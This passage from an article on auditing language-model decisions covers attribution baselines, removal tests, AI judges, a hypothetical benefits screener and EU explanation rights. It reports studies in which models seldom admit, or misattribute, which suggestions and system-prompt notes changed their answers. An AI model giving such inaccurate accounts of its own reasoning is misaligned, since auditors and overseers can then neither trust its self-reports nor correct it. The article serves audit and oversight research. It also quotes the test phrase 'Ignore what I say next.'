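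Without the trial reports, the models often answered "uncertain" about the strange treatments. With the reports, they mostly gave the answer the original trials supported, even when the treatment had been replaced with a poison. The clinician role made no difference. The sceptical instruction made "uncertain" more common, but even then, swapping a real treatment for a strange one raised the average rate of "uncertain" answers by less than 13 percentage points in every model.

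The models therefore relied heavily on the evidence and somewhat on the instruction. Mo and colleagues did not test the sceptical instruction without the trial reports, which is one of the four runs needed to measure an interaction between the two. They also did not compare their results with attribution scores.

*What Counts as Evidence?* (2026) reports a clearer case of interaction, from tests of three Qwen models on 500 invented situations. Some information, such as a source's track record, had little influence on the models' answers. Adding a fixed rule for weighing evidence made this information matter, although the rule did not favour any particular answer. Reorganising the same facts into a ledger did not account for the change. An auditor who finds that a model ignores some evidence has therefore shown this only under the instructions tested.

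### AI judges and their rubrics

Developers often use one language model to grade another's responses against a rubric, a written criterion such as "names the correct starting dose". For the judge, the response is task evidence and the rubric is part of the scaffold. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) tested how verdicts depend on each. Their judge was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and most of the rubrics came from HealthBench, a collection of medical conversations with clinician-written criteria.

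They first trained a classifier to predict the judge's verdicts from the rubric text alone. The classifier did better than chance, even after they corrected for one verdict being more common than the other. This doesn't prove that the judge ignored the responses. If hardly any response gives an exact dose, a perfect judge will fail most responses on a rubric that requires one, and a classifier can learn to predict those failures from the rubric.

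Bagaria and colleagues addressed this objection by changing either the response or the rubric and holding everything else fixed. A judge that tracks the change should reverse its verdict every time.

| What changed | Verdicts that reversed |
|---|---|
| A response that met the rubric became one that violated it (493 pairs) | 37.7% |
| The rubric became its opposite, with responses written by Gemma | 16.8% |
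| The rubric became its opposite, with responses written by Llama | 32.2% |

Random errors alone would not explain the rubric results, because a judge that tossed a coin each time would change its verdict in half the cases, and this judge tended to repeat its verdict. But the results don't show that it relied on the rubric instead of the response, since reversing the rubric changed even fewer verdicts. The percentages for the two parts also can't be fairly compared, because the tests used different responses.

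The judge was a small model, and a stronger one might do better. Another small model, Mistral-7B, wrote the opposing responses and the reversed rubrics. The researchers checked them, but some reversals may not have changed the correct verdict, in which case the judge was right to give the same verdict again. They did not compute attribution scores for the rubric or the response.

### The removal test

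The deletion tests in the dementia study altered whichever words had the highest attribution scores. Researchers can instead choose a piece of information in advance and test whether the answer depends on it. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, used information that points to a known answer, X, such as a user's remark that they think the answer is X but aren't sure. Their test has three steps:

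1. Ask the question with the remark included.
2. Ask it four more times without the remark.
3. If the model first answered X, call the remark influential if at most one of the four reruns also gives X, and non-influential if at least three do. If exactly two do, leave the case out.

If the model didn't answer X, the test counts the remark as having no influence. The test is therefore narrower than the earlier definition of reliance. For example, a wrong suggestion might change a model's output by prompting it to correct the user, but the test would not count this as influence.

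Four reruns are enough for clear cases but not borderline ones. If the model would answer X 10% of the time without the remark, the test labels the remark influential about 95% of the time. If it would answer X half the time without the remark, the test labels the remark influential in 31% of cases and non-influential in 31%, and leaves out the rest.

Zhou and colleagues used these labels to check whether models accurately report what influenced their answers. They asked each model to end its answer with a line naming any information it had depended on. They scored the models by balanced accuracy, which averages how often a model names a remark that influenced its answer and how often it correctly leaves out one that didn't. Guessing scores 0.50. Eleven frontier models scored between 0.50 and 0.66 on 1,708 questions with user suggestions. The table shows five of them.

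| Model | Influential suggestions acknowledged | Non-influential suggestions credited | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% | 0.66 |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 17% | 4% | 0.56 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10% | 2% | 0.54 |
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1% | 0% | 0.50 |

Most models rarely reported that a suggestion had changed their answer. GPT-5 mini often did, but it reported this almost as often when the suggestion had made no difference.

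The researchers then trained smaller models on their own answers, rewriting only the last line to match the result of the removal test. For Qwen3-8B, this raised balanced accuracy on user suggestions from 0.49 to 0.86. Some of that gain is easy to get, since a simple rule that credits the suggestion whenever the answer agrees with it scored 0.76 to 0.89 across the models and question sets. But that rule always gives credit when the answer and the suggestion agree, so it is useless for judging those answers. The trained Qwen3-8B still scored 0.77 on them.

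The training worked much less well for the system prompt, which is part of the scaffold. Zhou and colleagues placed an answer key there, a kind of information the training had not covered. Even when the instructions explicitly asked about the system prompt, the trained model disclosed only 34% to 37% of the notes that had influenced it. It disclosed 2% when the note was neutrally worded and just stated the answer. The model almost always followed such notes, and its accuracy was 1% when the note was wrong.

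### Self-reports and attribution scores

A model's statement about what influenced it is generated text and may be wrong like any other text it produces, whereas an attribution score is calculated from the model's gradients or outputs. Zhou and colleagues did not compute attribution scores, so the poor self-reports are not evidence against such scores.

In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) tested both self-reports and a simple kind of attribution. They had models choose between two options, such as two drugs, each rated low, medium or high on four attributes. They then fitted a logistic regression to the choices. For each decision, they calculated an attribute's contribution by multiplying its coefficient by the difference between the two options' ratings. This score is an attribution for the fitted regression, with a baseline in which the options tie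 on every attribute.

The regression predicted 80.4% of the models' choices on new problems. When asked which attribute had mattered most, the models named the one with the largest contribution in the regression only 61% of the time. In one setting, the researchers also removed attributes from the prompt to test whether those the regression ranked higher had more effect on the model's choices, and they report that their overall findings held. This was a favourable case for attribution because each prompt was a short table with four separate attributes, whereas an interview transcript is harder to divide into separate parts.

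*Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) compared attribution scores with an intervention on ordinary text. Adding a user's suggestion noticeably shifted two models' answers, though the models seldom acknowledged it. Large attribution scores fell mostly on the question and on spaces and punctuation that separate parts of the text. The indent token, for example, scored in the top 5% in 29.5% of its appearances.

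A token with no meaning of its own can affect a model's answer, so an auditor who dismisses scores on blank space as noise may miss a real effect. In one example with Gemma-4-E4B-it, an edit at a high-scoring filler token shifted the output towards the answers that the model gave under the intervention, perhaps because the model stores information from earlier words there. One example can't show how often filler tokens affect the answer.

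### Varying every part of the prompt

When a prompt can be divided into a few parts, researchers can test every combination of them. Lauziere, Daugherty and Kushner (2026) did this for the question "3+2=" in *A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance*. They put one of seven instructions, or none, before the question, along with any subset of a pool of ten worked examples, five of which were wrong. This gave 8 × 2¹⁰ = 8,192 prompts. They ran every prompt on Mistral-7B and GPT-OSS-20B and divided the probability that the next token was "5" by its probability given the question alone.

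They then fitted a regression in which each part of the prompt adds a fixed amount to the score. Four of the 17 estimates are below. An effect of 1 equals the probability the model assigns to "5" when given only the question.

| Part added | Mistral-7B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|
| "Pretend you're a math expert." | 0.05 | −3.06 |
| "Ignore what I say next." | 0.07 | −2.93 |
| "To do addition, subtract the two numbers." | 0.13 | 0.07 |
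| Wrong example: 1+3=2 | −0.45 | −0.75 |

Wrong examples lowered the score in both models, but the instructions had odd effects. Telling GPT-OSS-20B that it was a mathematician lowered its score more than any wrong example did, while telling it to add by subtracting raised the score slightly. This may be partly because the score counts only the next token. A model that responds to the first instruction by starting a sentence scores badly even if it then gives the right answer.

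The regression estimates were close to Shapley values for the same parts, with correlations of 0.969 for Mistral-7B and 0.997 for GPT-OSS-20B. This comparison is not an independent test of the attribution scores, because both calculations use the same 8,192 outputs and average a part's effect over combinations of the others, though with somewhat different weights.

The regression's intercept estimates the score for the question alone. That score is 1 by definition, but the estimates were 1.60 for Mistral-7B and 3.32 for GPT-OSS-20B. Errors this large are a sign of interactions, which a regression that only adds up separate effects can't represent.

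The same thing happens in the earlier depression example, where f = s + 3se. Fitting such a regression to its four possible outputs gives

f ≈ −0.75 + 2.5s + 1.5e

The effects of 2.5 and 1.5 match the Shapley values for a baseline that blanks everything, but the intercept is −0.75, whereas the true score with everything blank is 0. An auditor who wants the baseline score f(x′) should therefore run the model on the baseline instead of estimating it from a regression.

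When Lauziere and colleagues added interaction terms to their regression, they found that wrong examples often overlap in their effects. Most of the included interactions between two wrong examples were positive (11 of 14 in Mistral-7B and 7 of 9 in GPT-OSS-20B), so a second wrong example tended to do less damage than it would have done alone.

In *Explaining the Role of Evidence in Data-Driven Fact-Checking* (2026), Bussotti, Baraldi and colleagues held a claim fixed, removed different sets of evidence, and used SHAP and LIME to score each piece. On one dataset, a RoBERTa model's "refutes" verdicts depended mostly on the evidence. For its "supports" verdicts, only the intercept, the part of the score not attributed to any piece of evidence, clearly differed from zero. The model may have answered "supports" by default whenever it found nothing to contradict the claim. The researchers warn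 against treating the intercept as the causal effect of the claim, because it also reflects the model's general tendencies.

In a small comparison with one model and one dataset, SHAP and LIME scores matched people's labels of which evidence was useful better than Integrated Gradients scores did. Agreement with these labels doesn't measure how much the model relies on the evidence, because a model can use evidence that people consider irrelevant.

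### The example that settles a rule

Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2025), in *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?*, built prompts in which one example should matter more than the others. In one task, most examples turn two letters into four, which fits both "add two letters" and "double the letters". A single example turns three letters into five, which fits only "add two letters". They tested whether attribution methods could find this decisive example among ten. The tests used six models with 2 to 27 billion parameters and included only questions that the models answered correctly.

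Input erasure, which removes each example in turn, generally worked best. Among the gradient-based methods, the plain size of the gradient usually did best, and Integrated Gradients did worst on all six tasks.

The comparison was not entirely fair to Integrated Gradients. The researchers used the other methods to explain why the model preferred the right answer to the answer under the rival rule, but used Integrated Gradients to explain only the right answer. Contrasting two answers often gives more informative scores. The Integrated Gradients baseline also set every token to zero, including the question. Ye and colleagues suspect that a prompt partly faded toward zero no longer represents the same task, a problem that arises when the analyst doesn't hold the scaffold fixed. In a test with Gemma-2-2B, a baseline of padding tokens did worse than zeros.

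Erasure also often failed, even though the model needed the decisive example to know the rule. To find out why, the researchers removed that example and measured how often Gemma-2-2B still answered correctly under each rule.

| Rules that the examples leave open | Correct, first rule | Correct, second rule | Erasure ranks the decisive example first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed position or odd letter out | 98.0% | 0.5% | 56.0% |
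| Add or multiply | 34.5% | 65.5% | 92.2% |
| Type of verb or type of object | 100.0% | 0.0% | 50.3% |
| Verb form or first word | 98.0% | 2.0% | 50.0% |
| Adjective or title case | 68.5% | 31.5% | 51.1% |

In three of the tasks, the model almost always used the first rule by default. That rule was correct for half the questions, so removing the decisive example didn't change the answers to those questions. Erasure therefore had no change to detect in those cases, which is consistent with its success rate of 50% to 56%. Where the model had no strong default, as in the task about adding or multiplying, erasure found the decisive example 92% of the time. The last task fits this pattern less well, so default rules can't fully explain the results.

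Whether erasure was wrong in these cases depends on the question the attribution is meant to answer. A careful reader would need the decisive example to work out the rule. But if the model would have given the same answer without it, the model did not rely on it in the sense used here. An attribution method that ranked the example first would match the logic of the task but mislead an auditor who wanted to know what would change the output.

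### Backup causes, unnatural edits and cost

A backup cause produces the same answer when the apparent cause is missing. It can be a default rule or a second passage that states the same fact, in which case removing only one of the passages doesn't reveal its effect. Zhou and colleagues therefore use "non-influential" to mean only that they measured no change in the answer. The model may still have used the information internally.

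Edits can also change more than the researcher intended. A user's suggestion is easy to delete without affecting the question, but deleting a system prompt may change the model's task, and deleting one message from a conversation may make later messages incomprehensible. Replacing the text avoids gaps but introduces new content, such as two matching "N/A" entries or a reversed rubric that no clinician would write.

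An edited prompt is a real input, so rerunning the model shows how it responds to that edit. The impossibility theorem doesn't limit this kind of test, because the auditor observes the output directly instead of inferring it from attributions. It is still uncertain how far the result applies to other edits.

The number of runs is often the practical limit. Bussotti and colleagues used 500 runs per explanation for their smaller models and 100 for a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. They did not compute SHAP or LIME scores for GPT-4.1 Mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because each explanation would have taken hundreds of paid requests.

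The removal test takes fewer reruns when there is only one piece of information to check. Zhou and colleagues found that a single rerun usually gave the same label as four, but that rerun was one of the four, so the result overstates how reliable a single rerun is. If backup causes are possible, pieces also have to be removed in combination, and the number of reruns rises quickly. At four reruns per removal, removing each of ten pieces separately takes 40 reruns, while removing every possible combination takes 4 × (2¹⁰ − 1) = 4,092.

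## What an auditor can conclude and should report

Few auditors can do thousands of reruns for every decision, so they have to choose a handful of comparisons. The right ones depend on the audit question. The table gives a suitable baseline for each of three common questions and a mistake that a different baseline can cause.

| Audit question | Suitable baseline | Mistake with another baseline | Direct test |
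|---|---|---|---|
| Did the file drive this decision? | The same instructions with another file | Blanking the whole prompt gives the instructions part of the joint effect, so the file can look unimportant | Swap the file and rerun |
| Did the system prompt drive it? | The same file with a neutral system prompt | Keeping the system prompt in the baseline gives it a score of zero, so it can look irrelevant | Replace the system prompt and rerun |
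| Would the model treat another applicant the same way? | The other applicant's file with the same instructions | A blank file gives credit to facts that both applicants share, which can't explain a difference between them | Run both files |

When an audit question is about what the model would do with a different prompt, an auditor who can run that prompt should do so before relying on attribution scores. The scores become useful once a run has shown a difference. Suppose two applicants' files differ in 30 facts and the model rejects only one applicant. Running both files shows that the differences matter, but not which ones. Attributions that use the successful applicant's file as the baseline can rank the 30 facts, and the auditor can then test the top few by changing them one at a time.

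Matching decisions can also hide unequal treatment. If the model refuses everyone with a score above 0, it refuses applicants with scores of 3 and 0.2 alike, but only the second is close to approval. The auditor should therefore compare scores as well as decisions.

### A two-by-two test

Swapping the file measures the effect of the evidence, and replacing the system prompt measures the effect of the instructions. Doing both also measures their interaction. This takes four prompts: the original or neutral instructions, each with the original or a swapped file. If f(instructions, file) is the model score, then

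effect of file = f(original, original) − f(original, swapped)

effect of instructions = f(original, original) − f(neutral, original)

interaction = f(original, original) − f(original, swapped) − f(neutral, original) + f(neutral, swapped)

The interaction is the file's effect under the original instructions minus its effect under the neutral ones. This is the same calculation as in the earlier depression example, but with realistic text in place of blanks.

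Neutral instructions must ask for a decision in the same words as the original instructions, or the model may not give one. The auditor keeps the task and the answer format and removes only the suspect lines. The auditor can swap in another applicant's file to test the evidence as a whole, or a copy of the original file with one fact changed to test that fact.

### A hypothetical benefits screener

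Suppose two cities use language models to screen applications for a housing grant. Eligibility depends on income and household size, not past addresses. In each city, the model outputs REFUSE for an eligible applicant who has moved three times in a year. The model score is the logit of REFUSE minus the logit of APPROVE, so a positive score means refusal. The numbers in this example are invented.

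Each city publishes an attribution report whose baseline keeps the system prompt and blanks the file, and the two reports are identical. The score is 3.0 for the real prompt and −1.0 for the baseline, leaving a difference of 4.0 to divide among the parts of the prompt. The sentence about moving house gets 3.5, the rest of the file gets 0.5, and the system prompt gets nothing. A reader would probably conclude that the applicant's address history caused the refusal and that the city's instructions had no effect.

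An auditor then runs the two-by-two test. The swapped file is a copy in which the applicant has stayed at one address, and the neutral system prompt gives only the eligibility rules and the answer format.

| Instructions | File | City A | City B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Original | Swapped | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| Neutral | Original | −1.5 | 2.5 |
| Neutral | Swapped | −2.0 | −2.0 |

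These scores give the following effects:

| Effect | City A | City B |
|---|---|---|
| File, under original instructions | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| File, under neutral instructions | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Instructions, with original file | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Instructions, with swapped file | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Interaction | 4.5 | 0.5 |

City A's system prompt warns that frequent moves can be a sign of fraud. Under neutral instructions, the model approves the applicant, so the city can solve the problem by deleting that warning. City B's system prompt has no such warning, and its model penalises frequent moves even under neutral instructions. The city has to either tell the model to ignore addresses and test whether that works, or use another model.

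Nobody could have distinguished the cities from their attribution reports, because the baseline kept each city's system prompt in place. A baseline that combines the neutral instructions with the swapped file would have shown the difference. With that baseline, the Shapley values in City A are 2.75 for the file and 2.25 for the instructions, compared with 4.75 for the file and 0.25 for the instructions in City B.

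Even these values don't show an auditor which applicants the instructions affect. Suppose the four scores in a third city, in the order of the table, are 3.0, 0.25, 0.75 and −2.0. The Shapley values are the same as in City A, but there is no interaction. The third city's instructions push both applicants towards refusal, and the one who never moved is refused with a score of 0.25. City A's instructions don't affect that applicant.

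### Reading the four scores

The size of the interaction depends on the choice of model score. For example, logit differences of 4, 1, 3 and 0, in the same order, have an interaction of 4 − 1 − 3 + 0 = 0. The corresponding probabilities are 0.98, 0.73, 0.95 and 0.50, which give an interaction of −0.20. The two influences seem to overlap because probabilities can't rise above 1. From a low starting probability, they can instead seem to reinforce each other. Logit differences of 2, −2, −2 and −6 also have an interaction of 0, but their probabilities give an interaction of about 0.64. The auditor should therefore choose the score before running the test.

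An auditor who sees only the model's written answers can use the share of runs that end in REFUSE as the score. With n runs of each prompt, the standard error of the interaction is at most 1/√n, so a hundred runs of each of the four prompts give a 95% margin of at most about 20 percentage points. If the model picks between the two labels in proportion to their probabilities, that would be enough to detect City A's interaction of 77 points, but not City B's of 3.

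Random variation also affects attribution scores. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) shows that Shapley values computed from randomly sampled outputs need not satisfy completeness, because the same combination of features can give a different result each time. Storing the first result for each combination and reusing it restores completeness. But the stored result may be unusual, so a residual of zero doesn't show that a second run would give the same attributions.

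Some models write out their reasoning before they answer. If the auditor swaps the file but keeps the old reasoning, that reasoning still discusses the original applicant, and the test may underestimate the file's effect. The model should therefore generate new reasoning for each of the four prompts. The result then includes the file's effect through the reasoning, which an attribution that holds the original reasoning fixed leaves out, so the two figures need not match.

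Four prompts also test only one applicant and one neutral wording. To make a claim about the screener as a whole, the auditor has to repeat the test on many files, preferably with two or three versions of the neutral instructions, since small changes in wording can affect the output unpredictably.

### A reporting list

An attribution report should give readers enough information to tell which question it answers and whether the answer is reliable. In July 2026, Sarpong and Commey published a ten-item checklist for this purpose. They describe it as a proposal, not a standard adopted by the research community. The table compares it with a shorter list for language model audits.

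| What to report | Why | In the 2026 checklist? |
|---|---|---|
| The score explained | Logits and probabilities can rank the same tokens differently | Yes |
| The baseline and the model's score on it | Attributions leave out whatever the baseline already produces | The baseline, but not its score |
| Results under at least two baselines | Each baseline hides what it shares with the input | No |
| The scaffold's share before any filtering | Filtering can make the evidence look more important than it was | Partly, as grouping and display choices |
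| The residual and the number of points | A large residual means that the scores don't account for the output | Partly, as step count and approximation error |
| A deletion or intervention check | The scores alone don't establish reliance | Yes, as a faithfulness test |

Naudot and colleagues measure the score of an empty prompt instead of assuming it is zero, because an empty string is still a valid input to a language model. In the screener example, the baseline score of −1.0 shows that the model leans towards approval when given the instructions but no file.

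An auditor should report results from two baselines, at least one of which changes the instructions. If each city had added a second report with a different kind of blank file, both reports would still have given the system prompt a score of zero, because neither baseline would have changed it. When two sets of results disagree, Sarpong and Commey recommend checking that both explain the same score for the same units of text, then comparing the baselines and the numerical errors. A disagreement is a real conflict between methods only if it remains after these checks.

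Some methods filter the prompt before scoring it. *Concept-Level Explainability for Auditing & Steering LLM Responses* (Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady, 2025) scores only words with substantial meaning, leaving out articles, prepositions and conjunctions. This makes the results easier to read but could hide an important part of an instruction. In "Refuse unless the applicant has children", the word "unless" would get no score, although replacing it with "if" would reverse the rule. If the analyst held the scaffold fixed, its share of the attribution is zero by construction, and the report should state this next to the figure.

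A residual means little without the number of points used. For the instruction-tuned version of Steerling-8B, Nguyen found a residual of 27% of the output change with 128 points and 13% with 2,048. The percentage can also be misleadingly large when the input and the baseline have almost the same score. Nguyen reduced this problem by adding up the gaps for all the explained tokens and dividing by their total change in score. An auditor explaining only one decision can report the gap in logits as well as the percentage.

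Comparing the result with a more precise calculation does not replace reporting the residual. In their sample checklist, Sarpong and Commey give an error below 1% for an image classifier, based on comparing a calculation that uses 200 points with one that uses 2,000. Both calculations would miss a jump in the output like the one in the earlier function, so they could agree even if the residual was large.

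A deletion or intervention check needs a random control, because almost any edit can change an output. When Amara and colleagues used their scores to choose which words to edit, the sentiment of the responses shifted by 0.252, about twice the 0.131 shift from random edits. The scores therefore helped to find influential words.

The 2026 checklist also covers items missing from the shorter list, such as random seeds, the axioms a method satisfies, known failure modes and how much the attributions change when the input changes slightly. It also includes a test in which the analyst randomises the model's weights or training labels and checks that the attributions change. An auditor who has the weights should include the weight randomisation test, which exposed the fault in one of the image generators described earlier.

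The checklist has no item for testing a model's instructions. Its two worked examples are a credit model with 14 columns of data and an image classifier, neither of which has a system prompt. Sarpong and Commey treat language models as an open problem and enter "N/A" for them in their table of preferred methods.

### Access to the model and its instructions

The tests an auditor can run depend on what the operator provides.

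| Access | What the auditor can do |
|---|---|
| Written answers only | Count decisions over repeated runs; compute Shapley values for a few parts of the prompt |
| Probabilities of the possible answers | Measure the model score with one run per prompt |
| Model weights | Compute gradients and Integrated Gradients; randomise the weights |

An outside auditor of a commercial model usually cannot use Integrated Gradients, because it requires access to the model's gradients. The methods from Naudot and colleagues and Amara and colleagues need only written answers, and Amara and colleagues applied theirs to GPT-4o mini, whose weights are not public. Both studies score a changed prompt by how similar in meaning its response is to a target text, such as the original response. This suits open-ended writing better than decisions. Two letters that differ only in the words "approved" and "refused"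 can score as very similar, so an auditor of a screening model should count the decisions instead.

An auditor can run the two-by-two test without the weights, but needs control of the system prompt. An auditor who is limited to submitting files can run only the two of the four prompts that have the original instructions. In the screener example, the scores would be 3.0 and −2.0 in both cities, and the auditor couldn't tell whether the problem came from the city's instructions or the model itself. Asking the model isn't a reliable substitute, because models' answers in earlier tests often left out the system prompt's influence.

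An operator that wants to keep its system prompt secret can still cooperate by letting the auditor work on its premises, or by running the neutral version itself and returning the scores. In the second case, the auditor needs some assurance that the operator changed only the lines it says it changed.

EU regulators have stronger powers. Under amendments reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the AI Office, part of the European Commission, can order companies to give it access to their AI systems and can appoint independent auditors. These powers mainly cover systems whose maker also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and systems that are part of very large online platforms or search engines. They would not normally cover a benefits screener that a contractor built on another company's model. National authorities would supervise that screener.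 Public bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain documentation through those authorities, but they can't run the four prompts with documents alone.

### Who chooses the baseline

The operator often computes the attributions, so it usually chooses the baseline too. This creates a conflict of interest, because the operator can choose reference data that hide the model's dependence on a feature. The auditor should choose at least one of the baselines and record the choice before seeing any results. The auditor should keep the reference files and the neutral instructions so someone else can repeat the calculation.

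The two sides may disagree about what counts as neutral. City A might argue that its fraud warning is part of the eligibility policy and belongs in any fair version of the prompt. The auditor can then run the test with each side's version and publish both results. If the refusal disappears only in the version without the warning, the dispute is about whether the city should have that policy, and no choice of baseline can settle it.

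### Explanations under EU law

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on a high-risk AI system significantly affects them. They can ask the organisation that used the system to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. High-risk systems include those that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* points out that the right applies even when a person makes the final decision, whereas Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, covers only solely automated decisions.

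Article 86 doesn't specify an attribution method or a baseline. City A could tell the applicant that the model recommended refusal because of frequent moves. That would be true but would leave out the instruction that made the moves matter. Attribution scores can't determine whether the instruction is a "main element" of the decision, because that is a legal question.

It is also unclear when people can use this right. The Act's general date of application was 2 August 2026, and Agent Liability EU gives that date for Article 86. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) then postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of how people use them, such as benefits screeners. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on a literal reading it already applies. But it covers only high-risk systems,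 and the rules that define them are in the postponed sections. An organisation could therefore argue that nobody can use the right before December 2027.

If an operator introduced a system before the new date, the Act generally applies to it only after its design changes significantly. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design hasn't changed.

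Technical standards don't yet provide an official baseline. Under the Act, regulators presume that a high-risk system complies with the relevant requirements if it follows the EU's harmonised standards. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the standards bodies had published only one of these, on quality management, and were still developing the rest. The closest thing to an official baseline is therefore the US commentary on Regulation B, which names two comparison groups for explaining a refusal of credit.

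The 2026 amendments affect how an auditor might test for discrimination. They allow providers and users of AI systems to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, to detect bias, but only if other data, including synthetic data, would not be effective. Two invented files that differ only in the applicant's ethnicity are enough to test whether the model responds to ethnicity directly. Finding out whether real applicants' addresses or job histories act as substitutes for ethnicity may still require real data.
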